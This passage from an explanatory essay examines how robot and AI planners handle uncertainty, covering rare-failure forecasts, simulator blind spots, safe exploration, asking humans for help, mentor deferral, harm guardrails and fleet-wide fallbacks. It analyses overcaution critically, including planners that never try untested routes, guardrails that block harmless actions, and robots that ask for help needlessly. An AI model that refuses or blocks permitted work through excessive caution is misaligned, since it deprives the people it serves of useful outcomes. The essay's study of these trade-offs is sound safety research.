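−6 → −4 → −2.67 → −1.78.

The worst of 100,000 queries would then produce the behaviour about 1.7% of the time (10^−1.78), although running each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly not have produced it.

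This forecast gives developers a warning before the first failure, which a zero-failure bound can't do. But the top 0.1% of 1,000 queries is a single query, so the forecast can be very sensitive to that query's probability. Halving the probability would lower the forecast from 1.7% to 0.6%, and doubling it would raise the forecast to 3.9%. The method also needs test queries that resemble the ones people will send, and users trying to provoke the behaviour may send queries that no sample of ordinary ones would contain.

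### When the simulator has the same blind spot

Simulated tests cost little, so developers can run many of them. Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles by 2020, about 36 times the mileage in RAND's calculation. Those miles would establish the rate of fatal crashes on the road only if fatal situations arose in the simulator as often, and in the same way, as in real traffic.

Suppose the courier's engineers build a simulator from the planner's own transition model, which has a crash rate of 0.001 and no variable for ice. A million simulated trips will produce about 1,000 crashes. This result is equally likely whether or not real ice is dangerous, so by Bayes' rule it can't change the odds that it is. Importance sampling would only reach the same wrong estimate with fewer trips, because it can make conditions in the model more frequent but can't add one that the model lacks.

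Learned simulators can also fail to reproduce dangers that were in their training data, as Kwon and colleagues' driving model did with obstacles. A planner tested inside that model could get a perfect score even if it drove through a place where an obstacle should be.

A shared simulator can still show that the planner's search missed a better plan, that the code has a bug, or that two modelled hazards are worse together than apart. To find errors in the model itself, the engineers need evidence from somewhere else, such as crash reports from other firms' robots, a simulator another team built from different data, or a real icy test track.

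Moss and colleagues suggest flying a sample of the safe test cases and comparing the real results with the simulated ones. A large mismatch would be a good reason to distrust the failure estimate, but a close match would be weaker evidence that the estimate is right, because the simulator could be accurate on ordinary approaches and wrong on the ones too dangerous to fly.

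## Testing, asking for help and falling back

So far the courier has chosen between its two routes using the evidence it already had. It can often do better by getting more evidence first, by asking a person, or by starting a plan that it can abandon. Each option can replace part of a hedge but has its own drawbacks.

### What an inspection is worth

At the drain-cover depot, there is a 40% chance that a loose cover makes the short route worth 7.5 per trip instead of 10. The depot is again about to send out 1,000 robots together by the same route. An inspector offers to check the covers first for a fee of 30. We assume she is right 90% of the time, whether or not a cover is loose.

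She will report a loose cover with probability 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42. The probability of a loose cover is then 86%, so the short route is worth 7.86 and the robots should take the long one, worth 8. If she reports no problem, the probability falls to 7% and the short route is worth 9.83. The average value per trip with an inspection is

0.42 × 8 + 0.58 × 9.83 = 9.06.

Without an inspection, the short route is worth 9. The inspection therefore gains 0.06 per robot, or 60 for the fleet, which is twice the fee. The inspection wouldn't be worth buying for fewer than 500 robots.

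All of the gain comes from cases where the report changes the route. If the inspector were right only 80% of the time, the short route would still be worth 8.18 after a bad report. The robots would take that route anyway, so the inspection would be worthless even if it were free. Her report can affect the decision only if her accuracy exceeds about 86%.

The best choice also depends on how likely a loose cover was to begin with. For 1,000 robots and the 90% inspector:

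| Probability of a loose cover | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Below 35% | Short route, no inspection |
| 35% to 96% | Inspect, then follow the report |
| Above 96% | Long route, no inspection |

The inspection is worth more to an operator who would otherwise hedge by using the long route. It raises the value per trip from 8 to 9.06, so it is worth buying for as few as 29 robots. But an operator who strictly follows the worst-case rule would never buy it, because a loose cover remains possible even after a good report, and the short route's worst case is still 7.5. Sharma and colleagues point out that, in general, worst-case planning can't balance exploration properly.

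### Caution that never ends

A planner can also learn by acting, as the Bayes-adaptive robot did when it tried the short route until its first crash. A robot that always takes the long route will have the same posterior after ten years as on the first day, and the same reason to hedge. Its safety record will look excellent, so people may not notice what it loses by never trying the short route.

Choi and Li (2025), in *Bayesian Ambiguity Contraction-based Adaptive Robust Markov Decision Processes for Adversarial Surveillance Missions*, let the uncertainty set shrink as data come in. In their simulation, an aircraft surveys 12 locations, each with one of three types of threat. It starts by planning for the worst type at every location. After each observation it updates the probability b(θ) of each type θ at that location, and then changes the set of types it considers:

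- If the most probable type has reached a high threshold, it keeps only that type.
- Otherwise it drops every type whose probability has fallen below a low threshold.

They compared this planner with one that kept all three types for the whole mission and one that always used the most probable type. The table gives averages over 100 runs of 2,000 steps. An exposure is an occasion when a threat detects the aircraft.

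| Planner | Total reward | Exposures |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinking set | 9,861 | 39 |
| Fixed set | 191 | 90 |
| Most probable type only | −7,782 | 241 |

The permanently cautious planner earned almost no reward and was also less safe than the one that learned. Each type of threat is best observed in its own way, so an aircraft can collect more information with less risk once its planner has identified the type. Choi and Li acknowledge that their set-up rewards planners that identify the threats.

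The aircraft could become less cautious because its cautious actions still produced useful observations. The courier learns nothing about the short route by taking the long one, so a shrinking set would change nothing until someone inspected the short route or sent a robot down it.

A planner that shrinks its set of types can also remove the true one. Choi and Li's planner never restores a type it has removed, and the true type is on its list from the start. Suppose a planner keeps only one type at each of the 12 locations as soon as that type's probability reaches 95%. If that probability is accurate and the locations are independent, there is up to a 46% chance that the planner commits to the wrong type in at least one location. A threat that later changes its behaviour would cause the same problem at any threshold.

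### Exploring from a trusted policy

To collect data on a risky option, a robot needs a way to retreat. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, start from a trusted policy that is safe but performs poorly, perhaps because it comes from a simulator or from old data. Their method, SOOPER, lets the robot try something new only if

cost so far + forecast cost + λ · model uncertainty < budget.

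The forecast assumes the robot takes the new action and the trusted policy takes over immediately afterwards. Suppose the budget is 10, the cost so far is 4 and the forecast is 3. With an uncertainty term of 2, the total is 9 and the robot goes ahead, but a term of 4 brings the total to 11, which is over budget, so the trusted policy takes over. As data accumulate, the uncertainty term shrinks, so the robot can go further before it has to fall back.

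The robot practises inside its learned model, where an episode ends whenever the robot would fall back to the trusted policy. It then receives, as reward, a low estimate of what the trusted policy would get from that point, so it learns to avoid the fallback where it can safely get more.

A robot that explores only for reward can still miss the best policy. It may be unable to prove that policy safe at the start, and it may never visit the states where it could learn that the policy is safe. SOOPER therefore adds a bonus for visiting uncertain states, even those with a low predicted reward. The courier could do something similar by driving the first stretch of the short route, where it can still turn round.

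Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within its limit in every episode of learning. They trained a remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five training runs, the car ended with about twice the reward of its trusted policy and stayed within the cost limit throughout.

The proof requires the trusted policy to be safe from every state exploration reaches, and a policy tested only from the depot may not be. The proof also requires accurate estimates of model uncertainty. The experiments used disagreement within an ensemble, which worked there but missed the obstacles in the driving simulator described earlier. The budget limits the average cost, so a crash costing 1,000 once in 500 episodes would add only 2 to the average.

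Offline planners can use a trusted policy too. In *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019), Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes let a new policy depart from the old one, the baseline, only where the data support it. For any action with too few records in a state, the new policy copies the baseline's probability. It gives the rest of the probability to the best of the well-recorded actions. Here is an example with a minimum of 50 records:

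| Action | Baseline | Records | Estimated value | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 600 | 9 | 0% |
| B | 39% | 390 | 10 | 99% |
| C | 1% | 10 | 12 | 1% |

A planner that trusted its estimates would always choose C, and a pessimistic one would probably never choose it. This method keeps choosing C 1% of the time, so after about 4,000 more visits to the state it should have enough records to judge C properly. With high probability, the new policy is no more than slightly worse than the baseline. But it never takes an action that the baseline never takes, so a courier whose baseline always uses the long route would keep using it.

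### Asking a person

Sometimes only a person can supply the missing information. If a robot is told to "place the bowl in the microwave" and sees a metal bowl and a plastic one, it can't learn which one the person meant by collecting more data. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, built a method called KnowNo for such cases. A language model proposes four possible next steps, the program adds "an option not listed here", and the model scores all five.

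KnowNo then keeps every option that scores above a cut-off, which it sets by conformal calibration on 400 examples with known answers. In a simple version with an 85% target, the cut-off is the score that the correct option reached in 341 of the 400 examples. Suppose the cut-off is 0.2. If the plastic bowl scores 0.55 and the metal one 0.35, the robot keeps both and asks which to use. If only one option scores above 0.2, it acts without asking. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) describes this as bounding the risk of failure without verifying any individual action.

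For longer plans, Ren and colleagues give each calibration example the lowest score among its correct steps. The target then applies to the whole plan instead of to each step.

They tested the method on a robot arm that sorted food according to a person's partly stated preferences, with a target of 75%.

| Method | Tasks completed | Steps with a request | Trials with a request |
|---|---|---|---|
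| KnowNo | 74% | 58% | 92% |
| Uncalibrated version | 72% | 72% | 100% |
| No help | 38% | 0% | 0% |

Help nearly doubled the success rate, but the robot needed it in almost every trial. Calibration limits failures, but the robot has to request help more often when its model is weaker. In a kitchen task, it requested help in 86% of cases with GPT-3.5 and 67% with a stronger model to meet the same planning target. Even with a completely uninformative model, a robot could meet any target by requesting help every time.

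Later work has tried to reduce the number of requests. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) lists several successors, including one that distinguishes ambiguous instructions from difficult tasks. In *CoFineLLM*, Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) change the language model itself, penalising it during training when a wrong action passes the cut-off along with the correct one. They tested this with a small model that moved objects around a simulated grid, comparing it with the same model after ordinary training.

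| Target | Steps with a request, ordinary training | Steps with a request, CoFineLLM | Correct plans, CoFineLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 97.0% |
| 90% | 7.2% | 4.4% | 97.6% |
| 95% | 12.7% | 9.7% | 98.7% |
| 96% | 14.4% | 13.3% | 99.0% |

The gain is large at low targets and small at 96%. Judging by the last column, the planner also seems more cautious than its operator requested, possibly because several different plans can complete the same mission. Someone who needs 95% of plans to be correct could try the 85% setting, which asks for help about a tenth as often as the 95% setting. They would need to confirm its success rate on new missions, because they would be choosing it after seeing the results.

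Ren and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the person always answers correctly. Suppose the courier sees a dark patch on the short route, with a 1% chance that it is a hole that would certainly cause a crash. Otherwise the route is safe. The short route is worth 0 and the long one 8, so without help the robot takes the long route. If an operator looks at the camera image and always answers correctly, the average value rises to

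0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 8 = 9.98.

The robot should therefore ask if making the request reduces the plan's value by less than 1.98. If the operator misses 5% of real holes, the value of asking falls to 1.48. If she misses 20%, perhaps because she has already cleared hundreds of harmless shadows that day, asking and following her answer is worth 7.98, slightly less than taking the long route without asking.

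Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, train a robot to consider how good the help is likely to be when deciding whether to ask for it. The robot explores tunnels, and a remote operator can send it a point to drive to. A conventional rule would call the operator when, for example, the robot has moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds. The learned policy also predicts how much progress the robot would make alone and how much it would make with help. In simulations and a study with a real robot, the policy improved exploration and reduced unnecessary alerts. It also gave novices better support without making experts perform worse.

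The operator still has to decide how heavily to penalise requests for help. In Jiang and colleagues' reward function, the robot earns 1 point for progress without help and at least 6 for an alert followed by successful help. It loses 1 point if the operator ignores an alert and the robot keeps making progress. With these values, the robot does better by asking whenever the operator is likely to respond and help. A site with one operator for 50 robots would probably want a larger penalty for taking up her time.

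### Deferring to a mentor and bounding harm

Cohen and Hutter take deferral further in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). Their idealised agent keeps a posterior over models of the world and takes the most probable ones until together they cover a chosen share of the probability. It then looks for the policy whose worst case across these models is best. At any step it can hand control to a mentor, who may be a person or a policy already known to be safe. It defers, roughly, when it expects the mentor to do better than its own worst case.

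They prove that, with high probability, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will not cause an event that has never happened before, even if nobody listed that event as a danger. For every model that fits the past, the agent also considers one that is identical until the new event occurs and predicts no reward afterwards. No past observation can rule this model out, so a pessimistic agent avoids the event. They also prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as the mentor, while the chance that it defers falls towards zero.

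The guarantee requires a true model of the world in the agent's list, a safe and available mentor, and far more computation than any real system has. It also covers good events, so the agent has the same reason to avoid a harmless shortcut no one has tried as to avoid a disaster, unless the mentor tries the shortcut first.

Bengio and colleagues put the caution in a separate guardrail in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). The guardrail estimates the probability that a proposed action causes harm and blocks the action if this is above a limit. Instead of averaging over theories of the world, it uses the theory τ with the largest value of

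P(τ | data) · P(harm | τ, action).

The cautious theory is the one with the largest product of its own probability and the harm probability it gives, so its product is at least as large as the true theory's. Once there are enough data to make the true theory the most probable one, the cautious theory must therefore give a harm probability at least as high as the true theory's. The guardrail may then overestimate the danger, but it won't underestimate it.

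At the drain-cover depot, the product is 0.4 × 0.0025 for the theory that the cover is loose and zero for the theory that the route is safe. The guardrail therefore uses a crash rate of 0.0025 and, with a limit of 0.002, blocks the short route, even though the average rate is 0.001. More clean trips wouldn't change this, because the product for the safe-route theory stays at zero however probable that theory becomes. Bengio and colleagues also give a version that drops theories with too little support. With a cut-off of 1%, the guardrail would drop the loose-cover theory after about 1,670 clean trips, but the robots can't make those trips while the guardrail blocks the route.

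The main objection is that such a guardrail could make a system much less useful, because a rich enough set of theories will nearly always include one in which a given action does harm. Searching that set also takes a lot of computation, and someone has to define harm before the guardrail can estimate it. Bengio and colleagues treat excessive caution and the computation required as open problems. Their bound is still useful for a few high-stakes actions where little is lost by blocking, but it is harder to justify when blocking an action can itself cause harm.

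### When the fallback is the hazard

*Back on Track* (Crosby, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests a monitor that estimates a robot's progress towards its goal. When progress stalls, a planner takes over for a few actions and then returns control. Across ten simulated tasks with 300 trials each, the success rate rose from 72.6% to 81.5%. On a real robot arm with a different policy, it rose from 40% to 60%.

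Crosby and colleagues ran each simulated trial with and without the monitor, so they could count the failing trials that an intervention rescued and the successful ones it broke. Overall, the monitor rescued about 267 more trials than it broke, out of 3,000. From that difference alone, an operator couldn't tell whether it had rescued 280 and broken 13 or rescued 667 and broken 400. False alarms were a particular risk at the start of a trial, when even runs that would succeed looked unpromising, so the team made the monitor much less sensitive for about the first three seconds.

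A fallback that helps a weak policy can harm a strong one. Suppose a monitor fires on 60% of the runs that would fail and 10% of those that would succeed. Among the runs where it fires, the fallback rescues half of those that would fail and breaks a fifth of those that would succeed. This adds about 7 points to the success rate of a policy that succeeds 72.6% of the time, but takes about 1.4 points from one that succeeds 98% of the time, because there are so few failures to rescue. The policy in the simulated tests reaches 98% on the standard version of the benchmark, and Crosby and colleagues varied the starting positions to produce enough failures to study.

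Stopping is the most common fallback, but it is less safe than people often assume, because a stopped robot can block an exit or trip someone. *Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) studies robots that have to cross a dense crowd. If each of ten people has an independent 10% chance of stepping into a given path, the path has only a 35% chance of staying clear. When every path looks too dangerous, the robot freezes. Trautman and Krause argue that better predictions of each person wouldn't solve this, because the robot has to model how people make room for one another.

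A power cut on 20 December 2025 turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. News reports and videos showed Waymo's driverless cars stopped at junctions, and the company suspended its service. Waymo wrote a few days later that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests came in a spike, the backlog delayed some answers, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was smaller.

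The requests became a hazard because the same event triggered them in many cars at once. A single car waiting for an answer at a dark junction is a minor nuisance. Suppose 1,000 courier robots share ten operators, who can together answer 600 requests an hour. The robots normally send 100 requests an hour and hardly ever wait. If a power cut makes every robot ask one question at the same moment, the last answer comes after 100 minutes.

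An average failure rate doesn't show whether robots stop independently or all together. If each of 1,000 robots independently has a 1% chance of being stopped at any given time, about ten will be stopped, and there will almost never be more than 25. If all the robots stop together 1% of the time, the average is still ten, but the number stopped is always either zero or 1,000. An operator who tests the fallback on one robot at a time will get the same result in both cases.

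The operator should test the fallback with the whole fleet in a simulator, including events such as power cuts, lost radio contact and sudden ice. A robot that pulls over does less harm than one that stops in a junction. Sending one answer to many robots also helps. Waymo planned a remedy of this kind, which would give its whole fleet information about an outage so that the cars could proceed more decisively.

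### Signs of too much and too little caution

Accident records mostly show cases where a planner was not cautious enough. To find cases where it was too cautious, an operator has to record the actions it rejected and estimate what would have happened if it had taken them.

| What to monitor | Sign of too little caution | Sign of too much caution |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate against the target | Below the target | Far above it, with many requests or fallbacks |
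| Requests for help | Failures on tasks where the robot did not ask | The operator nearly always approves the robot's first choice |
| Fallbacks | Failures with no fallback beforehand | Many broken runs compared with rescued ones |
| Uncertainty sets | Outcomes often fall outside the set | The set stays wide although relevant data are coming in |
| Rejected options | The planner keeps using an option after warning signs | Nobody has tested the option for months |
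| Fleet | Many robots fail in the same conditions | Many robots stop or ask at the same time |

Confident mistakes should be counted separately by cause. *From Debate to Decision (2026)* does this for a system in which several language models debate a question before a calibration step decides whether to act on the answer. In the 4,158 cases where the models had not all agreed on a wrong answer, the calibration step settled on a single wrong answer 2 times with a 95% target and 8 times with a 90% target. In another 586 cases, the models had all agreed on a wrong answer. Counting only the calibration step's mistakes in the first group would make the system look far more reliable than the models behind it.

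A long run of approvals suggests the robot may be asking too often, but doesn't prove it. If an operator has approved the robot's first choice 100 times in a row, the error rate could still be about 3%. Even at that rate, asking isn't worthwhile if a mistake is 10 times as bad as a request, but the operator should keep answering if a mistake is 1,000 times as bad.

The operator can check the fallback by replaying past cases in a simulator with and without the fallback, as Crosby and colleagues did. Where a failure would do little harm, the operator can also let the robot continue instead of falling back in a small random share of real cases. For an option that the robot never takes, such as the courier's short route, the operator has to schedule inspections or supervised trips, because normal operation won't produce any evidence about that option.

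Each measure should be reported separately for different conditions, because a courier that asks for help on every dry morning but drives onto ice without asking could still average a reasonable number of requests.
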